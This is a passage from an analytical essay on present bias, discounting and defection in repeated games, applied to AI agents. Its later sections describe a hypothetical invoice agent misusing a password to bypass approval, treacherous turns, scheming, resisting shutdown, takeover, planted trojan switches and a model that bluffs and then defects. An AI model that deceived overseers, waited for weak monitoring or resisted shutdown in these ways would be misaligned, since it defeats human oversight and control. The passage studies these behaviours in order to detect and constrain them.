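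The complexity explanation is less convincing for the snack choices, which required no arithmetic. It must also be reconciled with the finding that laboratory choices about money predict behavior such as saving, exercise and misconduct at school. Enke and colleagues suggest that people may use the same rough shortcuts in daily life, or that the laboratory choices do partly reflect time preferences. In support of the complexity explanation, they cite experiments in which noise or confusion produced an apparent demand for commitment, so such demand is not conclusive evidence of present bias either.

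### From a discount curve to a broken plan

If a hyperbolic curve did cause reversals, we should be able to measure someone's curve and predict when they will reverse. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022), in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, tried this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their analysis plan in advance. They estimated each person's discount rates for hypothetical sums of £820 and £1,000, then calculated the delays at which that person should prefer the £1,000 when both sums were some time away, but the £820 when it was immediate.

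Very few people reversed where the formula predicted they would. Most took the £820 both times. This doesn't rule out reversals, because the test used much longer delays than the estimates did (54 months on average, against about four), and people were less patient over these delays than the formulas predicted. The researchers suspect that shorter delays would have revealed some reversals. They also excluded most of the people they recruited, partly for erratic answers, leaving 107. But an earlier study that they describe, by Kable and Glimcher, had a similar result. Where the hyperbolic formula predicted a reversal, most participants did not change their choice, and those who did were as likely to switch against the prediction as with it.

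Glautier and colleagues also point out that a person's preferences can reverse without hyperbolic discounting. People discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Suppose someone discounts $50 by 8% a day and $100 by 5% a day, both exponentially, and can have the $50 in ten days or the $100 in twenty-five. They value the $50 at $22 and the $100 at $28, so they plan to wait for the $100. Ten days later, the $50 is available immediately and they value the $100 at $46, so they take the $50. The proof that exponential discounters never reverse assumes that they apply the same rate to rewards of every size.

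A discount curve measured at one moment is thus weak evidence about whether someone will keep to a plan. A front-end delay test is better evidence but still indirect, and Halevy's *Time Consistency* measured how often it is wrong. He asked people to choose between a sooner and a later payment, varying how far in the future the pair was, and asked them again when the time had come. At least half of them were time-consistent, but only about three quarters of these had stationary preferences. The remaining quarter would have failed a front-end delay test but kept to their plans. About half of the people who were not time-consistent had stationary preferences, so they would have passed the test and then changed their minds. If exactly half the participants were time-consistent, the test would have misjudged roughly three people in eight.

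## How present bias can end a long run of cooperation

In a repeated game, the smaller, sooner reward is what an agent can gain by defecting now, and the larger, later reward is the future cooperation it would lose by doing so. An agent with present bias may therefore plan to keep cooperating, then reverse its preference and defect when a large enough immediate gain becomes available.

### A gain the agent plans to refuse

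The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published model. An agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, in which cooperation yields 2 more per round than its breakdown. Its partner follows the Grim Strategy, so a single defection ends cooperation for good. The agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

Suppose the agent considers in round 1 what it would do if round 50 offered an unusual one-off gain from defecting, over and above what cooperating pays in that round. Defecting would cost it 2 points in round 51, another 2 in round 52, and so on. From round 1, both the gain and the losses lie in the future, so β multiplies all of them and drops out of the comparison. Measured in points of round 50, the lost cooperation is worth

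2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 9 = 18.

The agent therefore plans to refuse any gain below 18. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 has the same threshold. When round 50 arrives, the gain is immediate and is no longer multiplied by β, but the losses still are. The losses now count for 0.5 × 18 = 9, so the agent takes any gain above 9.

| One-off gain from defecting | In advance, the agent plans to | In the round itself, it will |
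|---|---|---|
| 6 | refuse | refuse |
| 12 | refuse | defect |
| 20 | defect | defect |

Only the middle row shows a preference reversal. By the agent's earlier calculation, taking the 12 is a mistake that leaves it 6 points worse off.

More generally, if cooperation is worth c more per round than its breakdown, the agent values the future it would lose by defecting at L = cδ / (1 − δ) in advance and at βL at the moment of choice. It plans to refuse any gain between those two values, then takes it when the moment comes. A milder bias narrows the range, and with β above two thirds this agent would refuse the gain of 12. A higher δ raises the whole range. At δ = 0.99 it runs from 99 to 198, so the agent would refuse 12 even with β still at 0.5.

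The agent cooperates for a long time before the lapse because ordinary rounds offer only 2 points for defecting, well below the threshold of 9, and the larger gain of 12 points is rare. Present bias doesn't explain the long run, since the same agent would defect in round 1 if every round offered 12 points.

Suppose the gain of 12 appears at random in one round in a hundred. A naive agent cooperates until that round and then defects. The chance that the gain has not appeared after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, so the median agent defects in round 69, and about one in twenty is still cooperating after 300 rounds. An observer who watched an agent through 200 rounds without the gain would learn that large gains are rare, but not what the agent does when one appears. If the observer asked, the agent would sincerely say that it would refuse the gain.

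The weights in the pure hyperbolic formula shrink so slowly that their sum over an endless future is infinite. An agent that used them in a game it expected never to end would therefore turn down any finite gain from defecting. If each round has only a 95% chance of leading to another, the sum is finite. With k = 1 per round, the lost cooperation is worth about 17.9 points seen from ten rounds away, and about 4.3 at the moment of choice. An agent that knew the date of a 12-point gain would plan to refuse it, then change its mind three rounds before the gain came.

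### What foresight changes

A sophisticated agent knows that it will take the 12 when the chance comes, so it expects cooperation to end at some point. This makes the future slightly less valuable to it now.

Let V be the value of still being in the cooperative relationship at the start of a round, compared with being in its breakdown. Each round brings 2 points. In one round in a hundred, the agent also collects 12 and cooperation ends; otherwise the relationship carries on into the next round, discounted by 0.9. So

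V = 2 + 0.01 × 12 + 0.99 × 0.9 × V,

which gives V = 2.12 / 0.109 ≈ 19.45. For an agent sure that it would never lapse, V would be 20. At the moment of choice, the agent weights the next round's V by βδ = 0.45, so its threshold is about 8.75 instead of 9.

Foresight thus makes the agent very slightly easier to tempt. The agent still defects in the same round as the naive agent, though it could predict its defection. It would like a lock on all its later choices to prevent this, but values that lock at only 0.25 points today, an eighth of what one round of cooperation brings.

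For gains a little below 9, whether the agent gives in can depend on whether it expects to. If the rare gain is 8.8, an agent that expects to resist has a threshold of 9 and resists. An agent with the same discount function that expects to give in has a threshold of about 8.62 and gives in. Both predictions come true, which fits Ainslie's account of how people resist temptation.

Lapses become more damaging as they become more frequent.

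| How often the gain of 12 appears | Largest gain a sophisticated agent refuses | Median round of the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round in 100 | 8.75 | 69 |
| 1 round in 20 | 8.07 | 14 |
| 1 round in 10 | 7.58 | 7 |
| 1 round in 5 | 7.07 | 4 |
| every round | 6.30 | 1 |

The threshold never falls below 6.3, because the agent's future still includes the 12 points it expects to take. An ordinary gain of 2 therefore never makes the agent defect, however often the large gain appears. Cooperation in ordinary rounds fails only if the ordinary gain is already close to the threshold. Suppose the ordinary gain were 8. If the gain of 12 appeared in more than one round in 18, the threshold would drop below 8, and the sophisticated agent would defect in round 1. A naive agent would cooperate until the gain of 12 appeared, because it wouldn't foresee its own defection.

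Cooperation can also break down without a rare gain. Suppose the ordinary gain from defecting is 2 and the agent believes it will defect in the next round anyway. Cooperating now then preserves only one more good round, which is worth 4 points more than breakdown. A present-biased agent weights those points at 0.45, so they are worth 1.8 to it, less than the 2 it gets by defecting now. An exponential agent with δ = 0.9 values the same round at 3.6, so it cooperates. A present-biased agent's cooperation therefore depends partly on whether it expects to keep cooperating.

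The partner can also end the cooperation. Suppose it gains 2 in each quiet round and loses 100 when the agent lapses. If the agent lapses once in 100 rounds, the partner still comes out ahead, since the 99 quiet rounds bring 198. If lapses come more often than once in 51 rounds, the partner does better to stop, provided it can estimate how often they come. With a naive agent, it has no evidence for that estimate until the first lapse.

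### Present-biased players in the theory of repeated games

In *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008) develop the general theory for players who foresee their own bias. They study infinitely repeated games in which every player discounts quasi-hyperbolically and sees the others' past actions. In their equilibrium, each player chooses the action that is best by its current preferences, taking as given what the other players and its own later selves will do.

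They also define an effective discount factor, the constant factor that would give an endless stream of equal payoffs the same total value:

βδ / (1 − δ + βδ).

For β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the effective discount factor is about 0.818. An exponential discounter with that factor values the lost cooperation at 2 × 0.818 / 0.182 = 9, the same threshold as before. At the moment of choice, the biased agent therefore acts like a much less patient agent with consistent preferences, and differs only in what it had planned. Ordinary cooperation also requires more patience under present bias. With a gain of 2 from defecting and a loss of 2 in each later round, a β of 0.5 raises the minimum δ from one half to two thirds.

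For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chade and colleagues prove that reducing present bias, with δ held fixed, never shrinks the set of outcomes that players can sustain. They construct another game where this fails. They also show that present bias does more harm than an equal amount of plain impatience. If two pairs of players have the same effective factor, the less biased pair can sustain every outcome that the more biased pair can, and sometimes more.

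One example from Chade and colleagues contains a reversal of the kind calculated above. A player with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7 can gain 1 extra point by defecting in the second round, but then does worse in later rounds. The total future loss is equivalent to 1.71 points when judged from the first round and 0.57 when judged from the second. So in the first round the player wants to cooperate in the second, but when the second round comes it prefers to defect. The conflict disappears if the other player responds to every departure from the agreed course with permanent defection. Chade and colleagues prove that players can always sustain an equilibrium course of play with threats of this sort, under which a player's earlier and later selves agree.

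The players in this model never defect by surprise. The same game repeats every round and all players anticipate their own and each other's bias, so a player that resists temptation in round 1 also resists it in round 1,000. A sudden defection requires a temptation that varies and an agent or partner that fails to foresee the agent's response to it, and the model includes neither.

How the partner punishes also matters. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* uses theory and simulations to argue that present bias undermines forgiving strategies such as tit-for-tat but has little effect on cooperation under grim ones. In the running example, an agent facing tit-for-tat can defect once, accept 0 in the next round to make up for it, and return to 3 a round. The 3 points it loses in that next round are worth 2.7 to it when it plans ahead, but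 only 1.35 when it is about to act. Defecting gains it 2 points, so a naive agent plans to cooperate but defects in round 1. It then makes amends, because giving up 1 point now is worthwhile for 3 in the next round, and defects again in the round after. It averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Supervisors would notice this pattern quickly, whereas a grim partner gets long stretches of good behaviour and then one very damaging lapse.

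Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, consider a cartel whose temptation to cheat varies with demand. Each firm keeps its prices high because it fears retaliation if it undercuts the others. Undercutting often brings more than usual when demand is high, so the agreement is under most strain during booms. To prevent cheating, the firms settle for lower prices and profits in those periods, which reduces the gain from undercutting. Rotemberg and Saloner cite American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s as behaving consistently with the model.

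This argument doesn't depend on present bias. Cooperation in it weakens but doesn't collapse, because the firms know how large a temptation they can resist. Someone supervising a present-biased agent could also limit temptation, for example by capping how many invoices one password can approve, but they would need the right cap. If they relied on the agent's sincere answers, they would allow gains of up to 18, and the agent would defect for any gain over 9.

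### Experiments on discounting and defection

The best-known animal experiment, Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied when blue jays could eat the food they earned. Eight jays chose freely between two perches, while the experimenters controlled the moves of a second jay in the next compartment. The chooser got four pellets if both birds cooperated, two if both defected, six if it alone defected and none if it alone cooperated. The partner either always defected or played tit-for-tat. In half the treatments, the food from each play dropped into a transparent box, and the bird could not eat it until four plays were over.

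The experimenters first used other payoffs to get the birds cooperating, then switched to the Prisoner's Dilemma for about 1,000 choices. Cooperation stayed high only when the partner played tit-for-tat and the food accumulated. When the birds could eat after every play, cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner declined on average, although three of the eight birds kept cooperating.

Against tit-for-tat, a bird that defects once gains two extra pellets now and loses four on the next play, so it is better off defecting if it gives the next play's food less than half the weight of this one's. Stephens and colleagues cite estimates that the first second of delay can cut the value of food by as much as half. Accumulation removes most of the difference in delay, since the bird gets the food from all four plays together.

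The experiment is good evidence that discounting can undermine cooperation, but weak evidence for a sudden lapse, because the jays' cooperation eroded over hundreds of plays and the temptation was the same each time. It also cannot distinguish present bias from steep but consistent discounting, because jays cannot report their plans. Similarly, Green, Price and Hamburger found in *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon* that pigeons generally defected even against tit-for-tat.

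The early evidence in people is correlational. Harris (2001), a student paper on delay discounting and the Prisoner's Dilemma, estimated the discount rate k for 35 people from choices between immediate and delayed money, then had them play 40 rounds against a computer that used tit-for-tat. People with a higher k defected more (r = 0.415), so discounting accounted for about a sixth of the variation in defection. The full article, *Delay Discounting and Performance on the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Harris and Madden), appeared in 2002. *The Relationship Between Temporal Discounting and the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2007) found the same link over 60 rounds among 31 people who misused prescription opioids.

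These correlations are hard to interpret as discounting, because 40 rounds in one sitting involve hardly any waiting. Kim (2017), in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, makes the related objection that experimenters running laboratory games usually pay for all the rounds at the end of the session, which leaves no delay to discount over. Impulsive people may defect more for some other reason, such as attending less to what the computer does.

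Kim's solution was to spread out the payments. In his first experiment, 226 students played twenty repeated games in one session, with a 75% chance after each round that the game would continue. Each student received the earnings from one of the games, round by round, over the following weeks or months. One group received the first round's earnings that day and the rest at monthly intervals. Another group had the same schedule, starting a month later.

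This is a front-end delay applied to a whole game. An exponential discounter would play the same way in both groups, but averaged over all the games, 71% of the students cooperated in the first round when the first payment was immediate, and 83% did when it was a month away. The gap was not significant in the first game and reached 22 percentage points in the last. The published version, Kim (2023), *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, also concludes that present bias reduces cooperation.

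The effect is surprisingly large, though. Defecting earned a student $1 more immediately but cost $2 in every later round if the partner never forgave. With the students' average monthly δ of 0.87 and the 75% chance of continuing, β would have to be below about 0.26 for defection to pay, but the measured β averaged almost exactly 1. In one of Kim's robustness checks, a student's own β predicted cooperation only in the group with the delay, where present bias should have made no difference. The delay may have worked partly by changing what students expected of each other, a possibility Kim mentions.

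All the decisions in that experiment took place in one session, so no student had time to abandon a plan. In Kim's second experiment, people recruited online played a single repeated game at one round a week and were paid weekly. In the first week, they also recorded what they intended to do in the second. Kim measured their time preferences with Halevy's method, asking the same questions again after three weeks.

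More present-biased people cooperated less, while ordinary patience made no difference. People with time-consistent preferences were less likely to depart from their recorded plans. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the mechanism in the 12-point example. However, the people who tended to break off mutual cooperation were those whose time preferences had changed between the two measurements, which suggests a change of taste rather than a stable bias reacting to a nearby reward. Present-biased and impatient people were also more likely to drop out, which makes comparisons of later weeks less reliable.

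Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, found that people cooperate much less when only the benefits of cooperation are delayed, and more when only the costs are. However, the review *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* reports that altruistic choices don't show the classic time inconsistency. If someone cooperates because they care about the other party, the calculation with 9 and 18 leaves out part of their reason for cooperating, and they may resist gains that it predicts they would take.

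### What an immediate payoff could be for a trained agent

The experiments paid birds in food and people in money, and the models assume that players receive a payoff in each round. None of them shows what, if anything, serves as a payoff for a trained AI system, so the suggestions below are conjecture.

One candidate is the reward signal from training. During training, each reward arrives at a definite step, so it is clear what "sooner" means. But an agent in ordinary use may receive no reward, and it is uncertain whether a trained agent values the signal itself or the things that used to produce it.

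A finished task seems more plausible, because agents go on finishing tasks after training. Suppose the invoice agent values each cleared invoice, normally clears 50 a day, and has δ = 0.95 per day and β = 0.4. If it expects the company to shut it down for misusing the password, it stands to lose future work worth 50 × 19 = 950 invoices after discounting by δ. On Tuesday, clearing 400 invoices on Friday seems worth less than the work it would lose. On Friday, β reduces the 950 to 380, so the agent uses the password. This requires the agent to care more about clearing an invoice today than clearing one tomorrow, which valuing cleared invoices doesn't imply.

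It is also unclear what would count as "now" for an agent that works in steps and sessions. The extra weight might fall on the next action, the current task, or the whole current session. In the last case, the agent would treat a gain at the end of a long session like one at the start, and would give less weight only to losses in later sessions. It could then cooperate within a session and still sacrifice the next one.

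Avoiding shutdown is the motive for defection that most worries people, but present bias explains it less well. The benefit of staying in operation is mostly future activity, and β shrinks that benefit along with the future losses from being caught. If resisting shutdown takes effort or ruins the current task, a present-biased agent has, if anything, less reason to resist than a consistent one. It would reverse its plan in the way described above only if it valued being in operation today for its own sake.

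## Other reasons a patient agent may suddenly defect

An agent can cooperate for years and then defect without any present bias, but if its preferences are consistent, its situation or beliefs must have changed first, as the opening section noted. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* reaches the same result in a model of an AI that can accept a one-time loss to end a constant risk of shutdown. The AI does best to do this either immediately or never.

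A time-consistent agent can also defect for reasons outside the model. Its chance of success may improve, the interaction may be nearing a known end, or the agent may learn that cooperation will bring it less than it thought. Some agents' choices follow cues in their surroundings and express no lasting preference.

### Waiting for an opening

Suppose the invoice agent has always meant to skip the approval rule, but somebody checks the access log every Monday. The agent doesn't use the shared password for three thousand invoices, then uses it the week the log checker resigns. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called this pattern a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once nobody can stop it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares it to *King Lear*, where the two older daughters profess boundless love for their father only while it serves their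 goals.

How long such an agent waits depends on how fast its chance of success is improving. In the running example, an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 loses 18 points of future cooperation by defecting. Suppose defection brings 40 points if it succeeds and ends cooperation either way. If the chance of success q is fixed, the agent defects when q is above 18/40, or 45%. If q is rising, the agent compares defecting now, worth 40q, with cooperating for one more round and then defecting, worth 0.9 × (2 + 40q′), where q′ is the next round's chance. The agent waits until q reaches 54% if q rises by one percentage point a round, and until 90% if it rises by five. A fast-improving chance of success thus keeps the agent cooperative, and a sign that the improvement has stalled can trigger defection.

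The agent's goal can also affect whether it defects. *Scheming AIs* (2023) contrasts maximising profit in a year with maximising it over all time. An agent with an unlimited goal of the second kind may find scheming worthwhile even when it is unlikely to succeed, because success would be so valuable to it. An agent may also defect because of a false belief. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) discusses trained systems that pursue their own goals and behave well in training to avoid modification. Such a system must expect the threat of modification to end at some point, but it may be mistaken. If it wrongly believed the threat had ended, it would defect with no real chance of success, and to an observer this would look like a lapse of self-control.

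The idea makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares Bostrom's argument to a reply some theologians make to the problem of evil, which is that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond our understanding. On both arguments, we can't infer how things are from how they seem. Danaher thinks this may reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity, or else give people another reason to worry.

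Under Bostrom's assumptions, passing tests is still some evidence that an AI is safe, but only up to a limit. Suppose engineers think there is a 60% chance that an AI is safe, a 30% chance that it is unsafe and would fail their tests, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe and would pass them all. Once it has passed, the chance that it is safe rises to 60/70, or about 86%. More tests of the same kind can't raise it further.

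There is little evidence that training by itself produces treacherous turns. A team in the US government's TrojAI programme built environments with a signal that represented an observer and rewards that favoured misbehaving at the right moment. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), no treacherous turn emerged from reinforcement learning alone. The environments were simple, so this result is only weak evidence about more capable systems.

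### Reaching a known last round

The opening section showed how a known last round undoes cooperation when both players reason backwards from it, which is called backward induction. Often only one side reasons this way. Suppose a supervisor follows the Grim Strategy and will end the arrangement after round 100, and the agent knows this. In round 100 the agent has no future payoff to lose, so it defects and gains the usual 2 points. In round 99 defecting would also gain 2 points, but the agent would lose the 4 extra points it can collect in round 100 (5 instead of 1), so it cooperates. An observer sees the agent cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect.

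The agent defects earlier for larger gains. If it gets a single chance to gain 12 points, it refuses while ten or more rounds remain after the current one and accepts when nine or fewer remain. It could have truthfully announced this rule in round 1.

People also defect late in repeated games. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. They gradually learned threshold strategies, cooperating up to some round as long as their partner did, and defecting from then on. In the eight-round game with the milder temptation to defect, cooperation in the first round rose to nearly 90% with experience, while cooperation in the last round fell towards zero.

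The best reply to a partner who will defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so the thresholds slowly moved earlier as students gained experience. Cooperation in the early rounds still lasted through all 30 games. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes one explanation for this early cooperation. If each player thinks the other might not be fully rational, both can gain by cooperating until the end is close.

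### Bad news about the future

An agent may also defect because cooperation has become less valuable. Suppose the agent in the running example expects the arrangement to last, then learns that there is a 5% chance in each round that the company will switch it off. The value of the future it would lose by defecting drops from 18 points to 11.8, so it now defects for a gain of 12, which it would have refused before. At a 4% risk, that value would be 12.7 and the agent would still refuse.

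The confrontation model can produce the same switch. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and loses 40 steps' reward by confronting humans. If the risk of shutdown is 0.5% per step, cooperating is worth about 67 steps' reward and confronting 59, so the AI cooperates. If it learns that the risk is 1%, cooperating is worth only about 50, so it confronts. The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which makes the AI more willing to confront than if it could fail.

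Political scientists study a similar problem in war. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* recounts James Fearon's 1995 argument that rational states can fight, even though both would do better to settle, because neither can bind itself to keep a bargain. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies this to AI. It argues that when both sides expect the balance of power to shift, they will find it hard to agree on peace because they expect the terms to change later. The side that expects to grow weaker then has a reason to act early.

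Bad news doesn't always lead an AI to defect, however. The essay *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* suggests that an AI with poor odds of success may hold off if it expects a later AI to create a world it would value. If no later AI is likely to do so, it has more reason to attempt a takeover anyway.

### A policy that follows cues

Suppose that in training, the invoice agent earned reward for finishing tasks marked "urgent" by any available means. After deployment, it follows the approval rule until somebody writes "urgent" above a batch of invoices, and then it uses the password. Its behaviour changes because its input has changed. It never planned to wait and then defect, and it has no ranking of sooner and later rewards that could reverse.

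*M-CARE* (2026) reports a small experiment with a Claude Haiku model playing a repeated game. In ten games without extra instructions, the two players cooperated in about 95% of rounds. In ten further games, the players had instructions to be "aggressive" or "defensive", and mutual defection became the most common outcome, although neither instruction mentioned defecting. The TrojAI team found that it could easily plant this kind of switch in behaviour, either by tampering with the training data or by having an agent imitate examples. A planted switch can look just like a treacherous turn, though the agent may have no long-term goal.

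### What each cause predicts

The table lists what each kind of agent would do if an experimenter changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

| Test | Present bias | Waiting for an opening | Known last round | Bad news | Cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for its plan in advance, if it answers truthfully | "I will refuse" if naive, "I will give in" if sophisticated | "I will defect when my odds are good enough" | "I will defect near the end" | "I will refuse unless my prospects worsen" | Depends on how the question is worded |
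| Adding the same delay to the gain and the losses | Refuses a gain it would have taken | No change | No change if the end moves too | No change | No change unless the cue changes |
| Offering a lock on its later choices | Accepts a free one, and pays for one if sophisticated | Declines, or accepts one it expects to escape | Declines, unless the partner insists on it | Wants an exit in case of bad news | No steady answer |
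| Announcing an end date | Gives in to smaller gains as the date approaches | Acts before the date if it would close the opening | Defects on or near the date | May defect on hearing the announcement | No change unless the date is a cue |
| Improving its odds of success | Defects at lower odds than it named in advance | Defects at the odds it had planned | Little effect in the last round, where failure costs it nothing | Defects, and accepts worse odds than before the news | No change unless the odds are a cue |

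The delay test is the best single test for present bias, because delaying all the payoffs equally doesn't by itself change a consistent agent's choice. The test can mislead if the delay changes anything else. For example, if the end date is fixed, delaying the choice leaves fewer rounds of cooperation to lose, which makes defection more attractive.

Any agent that weighs gains against losses is more likely to defect when the odds of success improve, so seeing more defection at better odds doesn't separate the causes. Comparing the odds at which the agent defects with the odds it earlier said it would need is more useful. With 40 points at stake, the present-biased agent says in advance that it would need a 45% chance of success, then defects at any chance above 22.5%. A consistent agent that answers truthfully defects at the odds it gave.

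The end-date test seems informative for language models. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that didn't know the game would stop after round 15 kept cooperating about 90% of the time until the end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which knew it was playing ten rounds, cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. The two studies used different games, so the comparison is only suggestive.

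### An agent that lied about its plan

The first row of the table relies on the agent being honest, but an agent waiting to defect would say that it will refuse, just as a naive present-biased agent would. Language models can produce such lies. In an example from *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), a model playing a prisoner decides to tell the other prisoner that it will cooperate, calls this a bluff, and defects.

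The experimenter can instead offer the agent a real but moderate temptation. In the running example, a present-biased agent takes any immediate gain above 9, while a consistent one takes only gains above 18. An agent that promises to refuse 12 points and then takes them is probably present-biased, since a patient liar would not reveal itself for a gain that small. If the agent refuses, present bias of that strength becomes unlikely, but the agent may still be waiting for a larger gain. Raising the offer to 25 doesn't rule that out, because an agent that suspects a test will refuse 25 as well.

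Offering the agent a lock gives better evidence, provided that the lock works. A naive agent that intends to refuse every such gain loses nothing by accepting a free lock, while an agent waiting for an opening worth 40 points gives up its chance to take it. The second agent may still accept, either because refusing would look suspicious or because it expects to get around the lock. If it accepts and the lock holds, it can't carry out its plan, even if it lied about its intentions. Refusal is weaker evidence of bad intent, because an honest agent might also want to keep its options open in case of bad news.

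### An agent whose recorded reasoning misleads

Many language models write out their reasoning before they choose, and reading it may help detect their lies. In the bluffing example, the model's plan appeared in its private notes. But such notes may not describe what produced the choice, even when the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

Affonso found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in more than half of final rounds, and that their reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso interprets this as a sign that the models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to such decisions. An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by explaining backward induction to the models before the game. If they then defected in the last round, their talk of fairness would seem a poor guide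 to their choices, although the explanation itself might have prompted them to defect.

The other four rows of the table rely on the agent's choices, so they can still be used when its written reasoning can't. Embrey and colleagues likewise identified threshold strategies from the students' moves. To detect a policy that follows cues, the experimenter can change the wording while keeping the payoffs and dates the same, then change the payoffs while keeping the wording the same. Suppose the invoice agent writes that it used the password because a late payment would cost the company money. If it still uses the password when lateness costs nothing, and stops when the word "urgent" is removed, its explanation was wrong.

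A policy could fail the delay test without being present-biased if it responds to words such as "now" and "immediately" in the way the invoice agent responds to "urgent". Testing it with many wordings, and with rewards whose timing it has to work out for itself, would show whether it responds to the delay or only to the words. If it reversed its choices in all of these settings, it would be fair to call it present-biased, whatever produced the behaviour.

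### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A commitment device helps a present-biased agent by holding it to its earlier plan, which was the good one. An agent that was waiting all along planned to defect, so its later choice doesn't conflict with its earlier plan, and a promise or a voluntary lock doesn't change that. The agent may even volunteer for a lock that it expects to outlast, because doing so earns trust. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, imagines an AI that spends decades making itself indispensable before it defects. A physically secure lock can still stop such an agent, but the agent has all that time to look for a weakness.

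Delaying the gain also affects the two agents differently. Suppose a company holds every large payment for one round before it clears. A gain of 12 is then worth only 0.45 × 12 = 5.4 to the present-biased agent, less than the 9 it would lose, so it refuses. This works even if the agent is naive and sees no need for a lock. A consistent agent with an opportunity worth 25 still values it at 22.5 after the delay, more than the 18 it would lose. Against that agent, the delay helps only if somebody uses the extra time to inspect the payment and cancel it.

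A binding arrangement can prevent defection caused by the approaching end of a game, even though the agent's preferences are consistent over time. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Refundable Deposits* for games with a known last round. In each round, players may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary, who returns each player's total at the end unless that player has deviated. Only the intermediary has to commit to anything, and in equilibrium every player chooses to pay.

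In a ten-round version of the running example, a deposit of 0.25 points a round is enough, because by the last round the agent has 2.25 points at stake, more than the 2 it could gain by defecting. The agent loses about 0.7 points in total by making the deposits early and getting them back late, but ten rounds of cooperation are worth about 13 points more than ten rounds of mutual defection. The scheme would be much harder to use on an agent waiting for an opening worth 40. In the endless version of the game, that agent would lose 18 points of cooperation by defecting, so its deposits would have to be worth more than 22 points to it. It would also have to believe that defecting could not win them back.

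## How training could produce or prevent time-inconsistent choice

A developer could deliberately build present bias into an AI system. A system could also acquire it by accident if it learns to cope with uncertain risks, blends the preferences of many people, or copies people who give in to temptation. The usual rules of reinforcement learning work against such a bias, at least within a single episode.

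### Building in a hyperbolic discount function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms can't use a hyperbolic discount function directly. In Q-learning, for example, the agent estimates the discounted reward it will collect after each possible action. It updates an estimate by moving it toward the reward it just received plus its estimate for the next situation multiplied by a fixed factor γ. This works only if every extra step of delay shrinks a reward by that same factor.

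Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got around this by training an agent to learn many estimates at once, each with its own γ, and then to combine them. The method relies on the fact that an average of exponential curves can be hyperbolic:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1 / (1 + kt).

With k = 1, for example, the averages of γ, γ² and γ³ as γ ranges from 0 to 1 are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which are the hyperbolic weights for delays of one, two and three steps. An agent can learn only finitely many estimates, so the researchers replaced the integral with a weighted sum.

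Averaging two value estimates with different discount factors is enough to produce a preference reversal. Suppose one estimate uses γ = 0.5 per day and the other γ = 0.99, and the agent must choose between 50 points and 100 points ten days later. Ten days before the 50 are due, it values them at 22.6 and the 100 at 40.9, so it plans to wait. When the 50 are available immediately, it values the 100 at 45.3 and takes the 50. An agent that used only one of the estimates would discount exponentially, so its preference would not reverse.

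Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, and Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that this design ignores the passage of time, because the agent combines its estimates with the same weights at every step. Moghimi and colleagues write that the agent's objective resets each time, so its behaviour may not be optimal for any single goal. The agent resembles the naive agent, which keeps replanning from the present.

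Their remedy is a policy that varies with the time since the start. After t days, the agent multiplies the weight on each estimate by γ^t and rescales the weights to sum to one. In the example, the weight on the γ = 0.5 estimate falls from a half to about 0.1% after ten days. The agent then values the later 100 at 90.3 and waits for it. It is resolute because it carries out the plan that was best at the start.

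Schultheis and colleagues also say that a fixed policy can't model preference reversals, but they mean a different kind of reversal from the one in the example. In theirs, an agent chooses differently between the same options at the same distance because more time has passed since the start. An agent that ignores elapsed time can't do this, but it can still change its choice as a reward gets closer if it can observe how close the reward is.

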